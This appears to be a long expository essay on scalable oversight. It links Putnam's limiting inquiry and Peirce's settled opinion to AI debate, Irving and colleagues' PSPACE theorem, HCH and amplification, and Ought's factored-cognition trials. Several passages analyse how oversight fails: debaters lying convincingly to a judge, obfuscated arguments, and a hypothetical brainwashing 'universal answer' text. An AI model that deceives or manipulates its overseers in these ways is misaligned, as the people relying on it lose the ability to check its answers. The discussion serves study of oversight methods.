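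The guarantee holds only if one of the two hypotheses is true. If black and white swans alternate forever, neither colour gets near 70% after the first few birds, and the inquirer settles on a false hypothesis and keeps it however many more birds she sees.

Putnam also asked which questions a method can settle if there is a fixed cap on how many times it can change its guess. Finding out whether a program halts on exactly one input takes at most two changes. The method runs the program on all inputs in parallel, guesses "no" at first, changes to "yes" when one run halts, and changes back to "no" if a second does. No cap works for the question of whether an odd number of programs on a given list will halt, because the guess may have to change every time one of them does, and the list can be any length. Capped methods therefore settle fewer questions than uncapped ones, and Putnam proved that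 they settle exactly those that can be built with "and", "or" and "not" from questions like whether a program halts, where a correct "yes" can always be confirmed eventually.

He also proved that the questions that can be settled in the limit are exactly those that can be answered with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts.

1. Suppose a method settles some question in the limit. Write a program that watches its guesses from now on and halts if they ever change.
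2. Ask the oracle whether this program halts. If it doesn't, the current guess is final. If it does, wait for the change and ask again. The guesses change only a finite number of times, so this ends with the right answer.
3. Conversely, suppose a machine can answer a question with the oracle's help. Replace each of the oracle's replies with the current guess about whether the program halts, and keep rerunning the machine.
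4. The machine consults the oracle only a finite number of times before it answers. Eventually all the guesses it relies on are right, and its answer stops changing.

So the only thing the oracle adds is the knowledge that a guess is final.

### A question that no method settles

Even this kind of inquiry can't settle some questions, such as whether a program halts on every input. Suppose a method M could settle this in the limit for every program. Since programs can contain a copy of their own text, we could write a program D that applies M to D itself. Given a number *n* as input, D computes M's guesses about whether D halts on every input, starting from the *n*th guess, and halts at the first "no".

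If M settles on "yes", it never guesses "no" after some point, and D runs forever on any input beyond that point, so M is wrong. If M settles on "no", D always finds another "no" and halts on every input, so M is wrong again. If M never settles, it also fails.

Evidence about whether a program halts on all inputs is never lost, unlike evidence about the grains of sand on the beach, because anyone can run the program on any input as many times as they like. For any single program, some fixed answer is also correct. An inquirer who always says "yes" is right about every program that halts on all inputs, but she is wrong about all the others. Converging on the right answer to a single question is therefore to a method's credit only if the method would also have converged on the opposite answer had that been the right one.

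Inquirers can settle more questions by taking limits of limits. Imagine a series of inquirers in which the first asks whether the program halts on input 1, the second whether it halts on inputs 1 and 2, and so on. Each can settle her own question in the limit. If the program halts on every input, all their final answers are "yes". Otherwise, the final answers are "no" from some inquirer onwards. The series of final answers therefore converges on the truth about whether the program halts on every input. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, proved that a finite number of nested limits is enough for any function that can be defined in arithmetic. Schubert, in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, suggested thinking of this as reasoning by an ever-growing community of machines. This resembles Peirce's unlimited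 community of inquirers, but on any given day only some members have reached their final answers, and nobody can tell which ones. There may never be a day after which no member's answer changes.

### When opinions merge

These results concern whether one method reaches the truth. Peirce also expected different inquirers to end up agreeing with each other, and the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about such agreement in 1962. In it, two people start with different prior probabilities (priors), watch the same endless stream of data, and update by the rules of probability (Bayesian updating). At each stage, the distance between their opinions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in the future of the stream. It is 0 if they agree about everything and 1 if they disagree as much as possible.

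Suppose two people, Ann and Bob, have priors such that whenever Bob gives an event some chance of happening, Ann does too, however small. This must hold even for events that no finite amount of data could establish, such as a coin landing heads exactly 60% of the time in the long run. Then, by Bob's own probabilities, the distance between their opinions is certain to shrink to zero. For Ann to be certain of this as well, the condition must also hold with their roles reversed.

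QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At first, one puts the chance of heads on the next toss at about 11% and the other at about 89%. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. The distance between their predictions for the whole future has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because they still disagree slightly about the long-run rate. Strictly, the theorem does not cover this coin, because both people spread their probability over every possible rate and so give zero probability to a rate of exactly 65%. Their merging follows from a different theorem.

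Without the condition, merging can fail completely. If Ann is certain that the coin lands heads 40% of the time and Bob is certain that the rate is 60%, no run of tosses will change either one's mind. They agree about which finite runs are possible, but the distance between their probability distributions starts at 1 and stays there.

The philosophers Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, call the condition "heavy-handed". They prove that under a weaker one, a rational person must be certain that she and the other will either reach consensus or polarise, meaning that their opinions end up as far apart as possible. Over a finite stretch, shared evidence can drive reasonable people apart even without extreme priors. In one of the paper's examples, one polling expert gives the first of two parties a 42% chance of winning an election, and another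 gives it 58%. Then they learn who has won each party's primary. The first expert had thought the first party's nominee was its weaker candidate, and the second had thought she was the strongest in the race. The first expert's estimate falls to 33% and the second's rises to 67%, and neither has made a mistake. Two judges who listen to the same debate could move apart in the same way.

Even when opinions merge, they need not merge on the truth. Suppose Ann and Bob both assume that each toss of a coin is independent of the others, when in fact the coin alternates strictly between heads and tails. Each will become more and more confident that the chance of heads is one half on every toss, and neither will notice that each toss is predictable from the last one. Two people who start with the same mistaken prior agree before they see any data. Merging also covers only predictions about future data.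 Ann and Bob might come to agree about every future tide on a beach while she remains confident that the number of grains of sand on it was even and he remains confident that it was odd.

### A debate has to stop

A debate of bounded length always ends with a verdict, but there are questions that inquiry can settle in the limit and such debates cannot. Suppose that a debate has at most a hundred statements of at most a hundred words, and that a computer could in principle reproduce the judge's verdicts. There are then only finitely many possible debates. The computer could go through them all, working back from the verdicts to find how the best players would argue, and so calculate the equilibrium answer. This would take absurdly long, but it is a decision procedure in the ordinary sense, with no changes of mind. By Turing's result, debates of this kind can't give the right answer to the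 halting question for every program. (When the judge's computing time is limited too, complexity theory narrows down the class of questions much further.)

A debater who claims that a program halts can name the step at which it does, if the debate leaves room to name and check it. The opponent can't point to any step that shows the program never halts, and should win if no halting step comes up before the debate ends. So the verdict is like the guess in the table at the moment somebody stops the run. Putnam's caps limit the number of changes, not the time. One change is always enough for the halting question, but it may come at any step, so a debate of a hundred statements can end before the statement that would have changed the judge's mind.

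This also limits what experimenters can learn from asking the judge for her opinion during a debate. If her opinion has stopped changing by the end, they know only that it hasn't changed recently. Even if developers ran debates of ten, a hundred and a thousand statements on the same question and got the same verdict each time, a longer debate could still change it, just as the ornithologist who has seen many black ravens could still see one of another color.

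## The debate game and its honest equilibrium

Although a longer debate might end differently, a debate of limited length can settle questions far beyond what the judge could work out alone, at least if the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues proved this for an idealised version of the game using complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve.

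### The rules

In a debate, two systems each answer a question, possibly with the same answer, and then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge then picks the winner by following instructions in ordinary language, such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

In a school debating competition, the organisers assign the sides, so a team may have to argue for something it thinks is false. In the debate game, debaters choose their own answers, so nobody has to lie, although a debater who can fool the judge will still win. School teams also lose marks for arguments they leave unanswered, but a debater in this game can win by refuting just one of the opponent's statements. Judges may find this rule hard to apply. If Bob makes one moving point and one misleading one, and Alice exposes the misleading one, Alice should win, but the judge may still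 be thinking about the moving one.

### The central claim and three hopes

Irving and colleagues claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob see a photograph and the judge does not. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob can't admit this, so he says the green thing is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details that fit with the rest of the picture, while Alice only has to describe what she sees. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice shows it to the judge.

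If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues hope for three more things:

- In every Nash equilibrium, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and look for details and counterarguments that the other has missed.
- Some version of gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which neural networks learn, can find approximate equilibria, and training is stable around them.
- At equilibrium, the debaters are about as capable as AI systems that developers train without any safety measures.

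The hope about capability matters because developers are less likely to use a method that weakens their systems. A system may need more capacity to argue for an answer than to know it. But looking for objections to one's own answer is a good way to think, so a strong system might do it anyway.

The hope about equilibria follows from stronger assumptions, though not from the central claim alone. Suppose that each question has one right answer, that both debaters know it, and that a debater who defends it against any other answer can always win before this judge. Suppose also that the judge tosses a coin when both give the same answer. A debater who always gives and defends the right answer will then win at least half the time, whatever the opponent does. Both debaters can do this, so at equilibrium each wins exactly half the time. If Bob sometimes gave a wrong answer, Alice could win more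 than half the time by always giving and defending the right one, because she would win whenever Bob was wrong and half the time otherwise. She could therefore gain by changing her strategy, so the two would not be in equilibrium. Under these assumptions, every equilibrium is honest.

The claim that lying is harder is weaker than the claim that the right answer can always win. If lies work on the judge for a few questions, the equilibrium answers to those questions may be lies. Earlier guarantees of honest equilibria allowed for a small fraction of such questions, but Li and colleagues designed their protocol to make honesty a dominant strategy on each question.

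### One line through the tree

The complete case for a holiday in Alaska would cover the weather, the beaches, the flights, the passport and the objections to every point about them. It forms a tree in which each statement branches into all the possible replies, and the tree is far too big to show to a judge. A debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that if both debaters are strong enough, the result of this one path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate any of the moves in a game of Go can still make a good guess at which of two professionals is better by watching them play once and looking at the score.

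This works only if the debaters stick to their original claims. If Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and Alice replies "Wait, no...Hawaii!", then Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. In the theory, the players have already found their best arguments, so Alice would have started with Hawaii if it were better. The rule would be odd in a conversation between friends, who change their minds as they learn from each other.

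Some questions need a longer debate than the limit allows. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who says so, provided she can defend the claim. Suppose the question is who would win a board game with perfect play, and the debate has room for 100 moves. Alice can say that the game will go on too long to tell, and then play to delay her defeat. If Bob beats her within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question; otherwise, she was right. Judges could be too generous, though, and let debaters plead ignorance about everything. Developers would notice if this happened all the time, but they might miss individual cases where Alice should have known the answer and Bob couldn't prove it.

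### A debate as a formula

To prove results about debate, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H, which takes a question and the statements made about it and returns 1 for "true" or 0 for "false". They require H to run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For an input of length 100, an algorithm whose number of steps is the square of the length needs 10,000 steps, while one whose steps double with each extra symbol needs more than 10³⁰, too many to finish in practice.

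The roles are now fixed, unlike in the rules above. Alice argues that the answer to a question *q* is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. Suppose Alice makes one statement *x*, and Bob makes one reply *y*. Alice can guarantee a win if there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge returns 1. Each further turn adds another "there is" for Alice or "for every" for Bob.

| Statements in the debate | When the answer is yes | Problems that this covers |
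|---|---|---|
| None | H(*q*) = 1 | P: a computer can find the answer in polynomial time |
| One | There is an *x* such that H(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP: a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time |
| Two | There is an *x* such that for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | The second level of the "polynomial hierarchy", a ladder of ever harder classes |
| Polynomially many | There is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* such that ... H(*q*, *x*, *y*, *z*, ...) = 1 | PSPACE: a computer can find the answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

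Irving and colleagues match the upper rows with existing ways of training AI. A system that learns to copy the judge's answers stays within P, while one that proposes solutions for the judge to check can reach NP. For example, a school timetable with no clashes may be very hard to find but is easy to check. The holiday game takes two statements if Alice names her place first and Bob then tries to name a better one.

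Every such formula is either true or false, so the debate always has an equilibrium answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, Ernst Zermelo already knew in 1913 that in any game of limited length where both players see all the moves and nobody can draw, one player has a winning strategy, a way of playing that wins whatever the other does. The result can fail when moves are hidden. If Bob secretly picks 0 or 1 and Alice wins by picking the same number, neither has a winning strategy. Irving and colleagues also consider debates where both sides make their statements at the same time, which is one reason they speak of Nash equilibria in general.

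### Counting the primes below 16

There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. The judge can subtract and can check whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check all sixteen numbers from 0 to 15. Alice has to say how many of her seven primes are in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get her count for the upper half. Bob picks the half where he thinks her count is wrong. They then do the same with that half, and so on.

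| Range | Primes in it | Alice's count | Her count for the lower half | Left for the upper half | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 to 11 |
| 8 to 11 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 to 9 |
| 8 to 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Alice now has to maintain that 9 is prime. The judge tries dividing it by 3, and Bob wins.

Alice could have put the extra prime in the lower half by saying that there were five primes from 0 to 7. Her count for the upper half would then have been right, and Bob would have picked the lower half. If her count for a range is wrong, her counts for its two halves can't both be right, because then they would add up to the right total. So Bob can always pick a half with a wrong count, until the range is a single number. If Alice had claimed six and given the true count each time, every choice by Bob would have led to a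 number she was right about.

Debate saves little work for sixteen numbers but far more for longer lists. To count the primes among all numbers with up to 200 binary digits, the best method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or more than 10³⁰. The debate takes 200 rounds of halving, after which the judge checks one number.

### Why debate reaches all of PSPACE

The theorem of Irving and colleagues states that for any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many statements solves it. They get this from a textbook result, which says that any question in PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula like the one in the last row of the first table. The proof of that result uses the same halving trick as the primes:

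1. Take a program that answers the question using *m* bits of memory, counting everything needed to describe the machine at one moment. There are 2ᵐ possible memory states. A program that returned to an earlier state would loop forever, so this one finishes within 2ᵐ steps. Let it stay in its final state after that.
2. Alice claims that the program answers yes, and states what the memory contains at the end. She then states what it contains halfway through.
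3. Bob picks the half of the run that he thinks is wrong. If Alice's claim about a stretch of the run is false, then at least one half is false too, whatever she says about the middle. If her claim is true and she gives the true middle state, both halves are true.
4. Each round halves the stretch, so after *m* rounds a single step of the program remains. The judge checks whether that step leads from the one memory state to the other.

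So Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the program's answer is yes. Since *m* grows only polynomially with the length of the question, there are polynomially many statements, and each is short enough for the judge to read.

Debates with such a judge also can't solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer can find the equilibrium answer by trying every possible debate. This may take a long time, but it needs little memory, because the computer only has to store the debate it is currently trying and who wins from the positions along it.

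PSPACE contains all of P and NP, along with problems such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Nearly all computer scientists believe it is much larger than P, but nobody has proved that it is larger at all.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge has to read surprisingly little. Suppose a calculation has a million elementary logical operations. Alice writes down the result of each one, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to see which operation Bob means, one bit for Alice's result and two for the inputs she used, 23 bits in all. If Alice has made no mistake, Bob has no wrong result to point to. In a longer debate, the same method can replace the judge's own work. Alice writes out the calculation that the judge would have done, and Bob points to one step of it. Brown-Cohen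 and colleagues prove that the number of bits the judge needs then grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. (Strictly, the result is about the class PSPACE/poly, which also lets the judge use some fixed notes for each length of question.) They count only what the judge reads, and the debaters may still have to write and search an extremely long transcript.

### What the analogy leaves out

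Irving and colleagues describe these results as "analogies only" and don't expect any practical system to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that, in principle, the judge's limitations need not constrain the system, which is limited only by the debaters' abilities and the developers' skill in training them. In the blog post introducing the method, they add that nothing guarantees that training will arrive at optimal play or correct statements.

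The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the debate about 200-digit binary numbers, an honest Alice would have to know the exact number of primes before she started, and Bob would have to know which half of a false count was wrong. Real debaters may know that an argument is false but be unable to find the faulty step, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

The halving trick also requires a calculation that involves no chance. Suppose Alice simulates a thousand tosses of a fair coin and says they all came up heads. Each toss is plausible on its own, so Bob can't point to a wrong one, although the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. In this case he could point to the total number of heads, but Irving and colleagues doubt that every dishonest simulation can be exposed this way. They also doubt that every judgment can be broken down as neatly as a count.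 The number of primes in a range is the sum of the numbers in its two halves, but a doctor can't add up five inconclusive symptoms this way, and a debater who attacks one of the five has not refuted the diagnosis. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

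Lechner and colleagues object that the theorem is about the wrong kind of advantage. They cite the widely held view that ordinary computers (or quantum computers) can efficiently simulate any physical machine. If that is right, even a very intelligent AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of problems in NP, let alone PSPACE. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve problems of this kind, but they think it does so because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature. An AI's advantage over its judge would then be mostly knowledge about the world rather than computing power.

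If they are right, the primes are a misleadingly easy example. A judge who doubts Alice about 9 can divide it by 3 herself, but if Alice says that a protein folds in a certain way, the judge can't check this by thinking about it. Irving and colleagues recognise the problem, and point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows the coin. They propose letting debaters reveal pieces of evidence, such as a small part of a huge image, but this works only if the debaters can't fake them. In their experiment with images of handwritten digits, debaters could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't alter them.

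### Games that define truth

Logicians had used games of this form long before anyone proposed them for training AI. Around 1960, the logician Jaakko Hintikka worked out rules for a game about a sentence, with one player who defends it and another who attacks it:

- For "there is", the defender picks an object.
- For "every", the attacker picks an object.
- For "or", the defender picks which part of the sentence to go on with.
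- For "and", the attacker picks the part.
- For "not", the players swap roles.

The game ends with a simple sentence such as "9 is prime" or "Carlo adores Maria", and the defender wins if that sentence is true. A sentence is true exactly when its defender has a winning strategy. This agrees with the standard definition of truth for formal languages, which Alfred Tarski gave in the 1930s.

Paul Lorenzen's games, from about the same time, look similar but test whether a sentence is provable, not whether it is true. His Proponent defends a sentence in a dialogue, and the Opponent wins by driving her into contradicting herself. He showed that, with suitable rules, she has a winning strategy exactly when the sentence is a theorem of intuitionistic logic. Facts about the world play no part, as *Dialogue semantics versus game theoretical semantics* points out. The Proponent can always win with "if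 it is raining, then it is raining", but she has no winning strategy for "it is raining", even when it is raining. An AI debate would come close to Lorenzen's game if the judge knew nothing about the subject and saw no evidence. She could then catch a debater only in a contradiction, so she would not catch one who lied consistently.

Philosophers disagree about how much these games explain. Wilfrid Hodges argued that the games are helpful metaphors and that some of the standard explanations don't work, while Erik Krabbe defended Lorenzen. One difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names after the biologist Richard Dawkins, is to say what a player achieves by winning. Hintikka suggested that the defender is looking for something while a hostile Nature tries to hide it, but nothing in the game corresponds to looking. AI debate doesn't have this difficulty because developers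 reward the winner, though the winner is whichever debater the judge picks.

Peirce had the idea of such games more than half a century earlier. Hilpinen (2004), in *On a Pragmatic Theory of Meaning and Knowledge*, quotes his 1903 example, "Some woman is adored by every Catholic". Peirce took this to mean that a "well-disposed" person with sufficient means could find a woman who would be adored by whichever Catholic an "ill-disposed" person then chose. In "every Catholic adores some woman", the ill-disposed person would choose first, and the other could name a different woman for each Catholic. Hilpinen explains that the two have opposite interests because someone who makes an assertion takes responsibility for it and suffers if it turns out to be false, while the listener suffers by accepting a falsehood and so has a reason to look for the case that refutes it. *Logical and Linguistic Games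 from Peirce to Grice to Hintikka* describes Peirce's conception of logic as virtually the same as Hintikka's.

Peirce also had an account of what happens after the last move. He thought we can explain a word by a definition or by a "precept", a set of instructions for finding what the word stands for. A chemistry textbook may define lithium by its atomic weight. Peirce's precept is to look for a glassy mineral that turns a flame crimson, and then to grind, dissolve and electrolyse it until a globule of pinkish, silvery metal appears. People can then test in a laboratory whether a given rock contains lithium. Hilpinen reads Peirce's settled opinion as a precept for the word "true". By definition, a proposition is true if its subject and predicate refer to the same thing, and the precept for finding true propositions is to inquire.

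The judge H makes the last move in a debate. If H returns the right verdict on every simple question, the debate formula is true exactly when Alice's claim is. But suppose the judge believes that 9 is prime, and Alice correctly says that there are six primes below 16. Bob picks the range 8 to 15, then 8 to 11, then 8 to 9, then 9. Alice truthfully says that 9 is not prime, and the judge rules against her. With this judge, the equilibrium answer is seven, even though both debaters know that 9 is 3 times 3. Alice could still win if the rules allowed her one more statement to point this out and the judge was willing to listen.

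## Amplification and its fixed points

In a debate, a judge's false belief can spoil the answer at the last move. In amplification, a person splits the questions and combines the replies at every step, so a false belief has many more chances to spoil the answer, and no opponent points it out. The result therefore depends on the person. It would be worse if the result also depended on the system's random starting answers.

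### One round of training

In each round of Christiano and colleagues' version of amplification, a human H asks the system X up to a fixed number of sub-questions, one at a time. Developers then train X to predict H's final answer from the original question alone. X therefore has to produce in one step what took H several, and it may learn a quite different method. Christiano and colleagues welcome this, because solving a problem piece by piece is often much less efficient than looking at it as a whole.

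Because H's time is expensive, developers also train a second model to copy how H chooses sub-questions and combines the replies, and this copy produces most of the training answers. H still has to keep supplying new examples because X's replies keep changing. Neither H nor the copy has to read all the material a question covers. If the question is about a hundred-page design document, H can read small parts of it and leave the rest to sub-questions.

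### Humans consulting HCH

If M is the system and Amp(M) is the person assisted by it, then M is a fixed point when M = Amp(M). This equality must hold for every question the person might ask along the way, not only for the questions developers care about.

Christiano illustrates HCH, the ideal case, with a man called Hugh, who consults a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so he is in effect consulting a copy of himself. Christiano thinks HCH is, for now, the best way to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he says it has plenty of problems. People want advice that matches what they would think after long and careful reflection, and HCH gives that vague idea one exact meaning. Like Peirce's settled opinion, HCH is about what someone *would* conclude. But Peirce imagines many inquirers who keep making new observations, whereas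 every copy in HCH has the same person's habits of thought.

A commenter asked what HCH could do if each copy of Hugh had one day and could ask ten questions, with ten levels of copies. That is a little over a billion days of work. Christiano guessed that this would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, though he said most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether a billion people can together build up an understanding that none of them has time to acquire.

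Nobody can build HCH itself, so Christiano also defines a version for any prediction algorithm P. Its answer is P's prediction of what the human would say after consulting that same version. He hopes such systems could be as capable as the learning algorithm behind them while still reflecting the human's judgment. But he says he doesn't know whether to expect this, and he suspects the prediction-based version would fall short of the algorithm's full abilities.

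### One fixed point, several or none

Suppose that Hugh asks the machine only questions that are smaller than the one he is working on, as another commenter suggested, and that sizes are whole numbers. Then there is exactly one fixed point:

1. Hugh has nothing smaller to ask about a question of the smallest size, so he answers it without the machine. At a fixed point, the machine must give the same answer.
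2. For a question of the next size up, he can ask only questions whose answers step 1 has already determined. So there is only one answer he can give.
3. The same reasoning applies to the next size, and so on through all of them.

Training also gets there from any starting point, if the system copies perfectly. The first round fixes the answers to the smallest questions, the second round fixes the next size, and so on. (This assumes that Hugh always gives the same answer when he sees the same question and the same replies.)

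The proof fails if answering a question can lead back to the same question. Suppose two witnesses, Smith and Jones, vouch for each other, and Hugh has no other evidence about either. He decides whether Smith is reliable by asking the machine whether Jones is, and vice versa. Yes/yes and no/no are both fixed points. If the machine starts with "yes" for Smith and "no" for Jones, training swaps the two answers every round, forever. Now suppose Jones calls Smith a liar, while Smith still vouches for Jones. Hugh will trust Jones exactly when the machine answers that Smith is reliable, and trust Smith exactly when it answers that Jones isn't, so no pair of answers is a fixed point.

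The commenter who asked about ten levels of copies, cousin_it, also raised the more worrying possibility under Christiano's post that HCH might return a "universal answer", a text that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same text as their own answer. If every copy of Hugh has read it, every copy will return it, and M = Amp(M) holds. This objection led Christiano to concede that ruling out bad solutions takes work. He added that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer".

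If each copy of Hugh could ask the machine only questions smaller than the one he was given, no text could become the answer to every question just because every copy had already read it. A copy with one of the smallest questions reads nothing from the machine, so he cannot get the text from it. But some copy might still write a dangerously persuasive text himself, for example because another copy asked for the best possible argument for something.

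We can easily tell which of two sums is smaller, but a question like whether a city should build a new tram line has no obvious size. Ought, an organisation that has run experiments on factored cognition, describes a way round this in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each person gets a budget of calls to other people and gives a share of it to every sub-question. For example, someone working out 351 × 5019 might use part of the budget on 300 × 5019. The budget shrinks at every level, so every chain of questions ends, and each question has only one answer for a given budget.

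Ought treats HCH as the limiting case in which the budget is unbounded. But answers don't always settle as the budget grows. If Hugh always asks what he would have concluded with one call fewer, and always finds a reason to conclude the opposite, then his answer alternates between "yes" and "no" with each added call, and the finite cases don't determine an answer for the unlimited one. The formula for the settled opinion can fail in the same way, because Peirce had to allow that opinion on some questions might swing back and forth forever.

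### A unique answer that is still wrong

Smaller questions guarantee a single fixed point, but they are not the only way to get one. Suppose a planner wants to know how many thousand people will board each of two new tram lines every day. She thinks that 5 thousand people will start their journeys on the first line, and that half of those who board the second line will change to the first. She thinks that 10 thousand will start on the second line, and that half of those who board the first will change to it. With *x* and *y* for the two totals, her estimates are:

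x = 5 + y/2

y = 10 + x/2

She asks the system for *y* when working out *x*, and for *x* when working out *y*. This is as circular as the case of the two witnesses, but here every starting point leads to the same fixed point.

| Round | *x* and *y*, starting from 0 and 0 | *x* and *y*, starting from 100 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 10 | 55 and 60 |
| 2 | 10 and 12.5 | 35 and 37.5 |
| 3 | 11.3 and 15 | 23.8 and 27.5 |
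| 6 | 13.1 and 16.4 | 14.7 and 18.0 |
| 10 | 13.3 and 16.7 | 13.4 and 16.7 |

The answers converge because each estimate picks up only half of the other's error, so the larger of the two errors at least halves each round. If everyone changed lines, the equations would be x = 5 + y and y = 10 + x, which have no solution, and the estimates would grow forever.

Suppose only a quarter of passengers will actually change lines. The true figures are 8 and 12 thousand, since 5 + 12/4 = 8 and 10 + 8/4 = 12. The system will still converge to 13.3 and 16.7, because those numbers follow from the planner's belief that half will change. More training only brings the system closer to them. She could find her mistake by counting passengers on existing lines, but nothing in the loop makes her do so.

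### Strong and weak factored cognition

The tram question at least splits up neatly. Whether people can split hard questions in general is the hypothesis of factored cognition, and it comes in two versions. In the comments on the essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a reader named Rohin distinguishes them:

- The strong version holds that a person can either answer any question correctly, or split it into sub-questions and combine their answers into the right one.
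- The weak version holds that for any question with a correct answer, there is some tree of sub-questions and answers that a person can check. She can verify each answer at the bottom directly, and each answer higher up if she assumes that the ones below it are correct. She also never accepts a wrong answer when the ones below it are right.

A student may be able to check every line of a proof but have no idea how to find one. The weak version then holds for her, but the strong version doesn't. HCH and amplification need the strong version, because the person has to think of the sub-questions. Debate needs only the weak version, but the debaters must be able to find the tree, so it requires less of people and more of the AI systems.

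Rohin mentions an argument that the weak version implies the strong one. The student could ask her copies to check every possible proof up to a thousand lines long, and one of them would find the proof. This works only if she can have unlimited copies, which no real training run could provide.

The essay's author thought the weak version "far too strong" to derive from assumptions about debate, because it covers every question that has a correct answer, and asked whether Rohin meant it as a definition of "correct answer". If there is a fact about how many grains of sand were on the beach yesterday, that question has a correct answer that no tree can support. Defining correct answers as those with a checkable tree avoids this counterexample, but inherits the old difficulties with defining truth by inquiry.

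Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that debate and HCH start from the same kind of tree, one that breaks a question into smaller ones. If the question is where to go on holiday, one copy of the traveller can look up flights, another the climate and a third the travel restrictions. Amplification trains a system to imitate small parts of this tree, then larger ones. In debate, the judge sees only one path through the tree, which an opponent picks while looking for a flaw, as in the proof that debate reaches PSPACE.

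If debate does approximate HCH, then any reason to trust HCH is also a reason to trust debate. The essay's author was unsure about HCH as a standard and wanted an argument for debate that didn't need it. Christiano and colleagues point out another difference. In amplification, a separate copy of the system answers each sub-question and is rewarded in training only for answering it well. In debate, the answers come from a debater defending a position on the main question.

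### Tests with an algorithm in the human's place

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop in 2018 on five puzzles, using a hand-written algorithm to split the questions. In one puzzle, a fixed shuffle moves each of 64 cards to a new position, and the question is where a given card will be after up to 63 shuffles. For 40 shuffles, the algorithm splits the question into where the card will be after 20 and where a card in that position will be after 20 more. It can look up where a single shuffle moves a card, but it doesn't have access to the whole rule.

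The system learned all five puzzles almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm for each puzzle, because splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it. This is the experiment's most encouraging result, since people could supply thousands of examples but not millions.

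The puzzle of finding the shortest route through a network breaks the rule about smaller questions. To decide where to go first, the algorithm queries the system with that same question. It then compares the reply with another candidate, which may be a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever is closer to the destination. The circularity is harmless because the system's current answer is replaced whenever a better one turns up. Hugh has no such test for the two witnesses, where nothing favours yes/yes over no/no.

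In the experiments, a slightly out-of-date average of the system's recent versions answered the sub-questions, and early trials suggested that this made training more stable. Christiano and colleagues also helped the system by choosing training questions that covered every sub-question the algorithm would ask. For real tasks, developers would have to work out which sub-questions people will need.

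### Tests with people

Ought (2018) reported seven one-hour online sessions in which it split questions among seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. In most sessions, the group worked on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and each person usually saw one small part of a question for 90 seconds. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought concluded that this approach, called factored cognition, was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that its participants could probably learn to answer these questions reliably with more time.

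A second trial replaced the tree with a relay. Each person worked on a mathematical programming puzzle for ten minutes, then left notes for the next person, who hadn't seen the earlier work. In 281 attempts at 40 puzzles, participants solved four. In the comments on a later account of the trial, *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, one participant remembered opening a ten-page document and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read it. He made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step that he could do without understanding the whole puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

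The four solved puzzles are hard to interpret. Some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles on their own, and fifteen of the puzzles got fewer than five attempts. One of the organisers said the difficulty might have come from the puzzles, the teams or the software, and drew no conclusion about factored cognition.

Both trials asked people to split the problems themselves, as the strong version requires. A third trial, by Ought (2020), came closer to the weak version. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a small tree of supporting claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step of the tree and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

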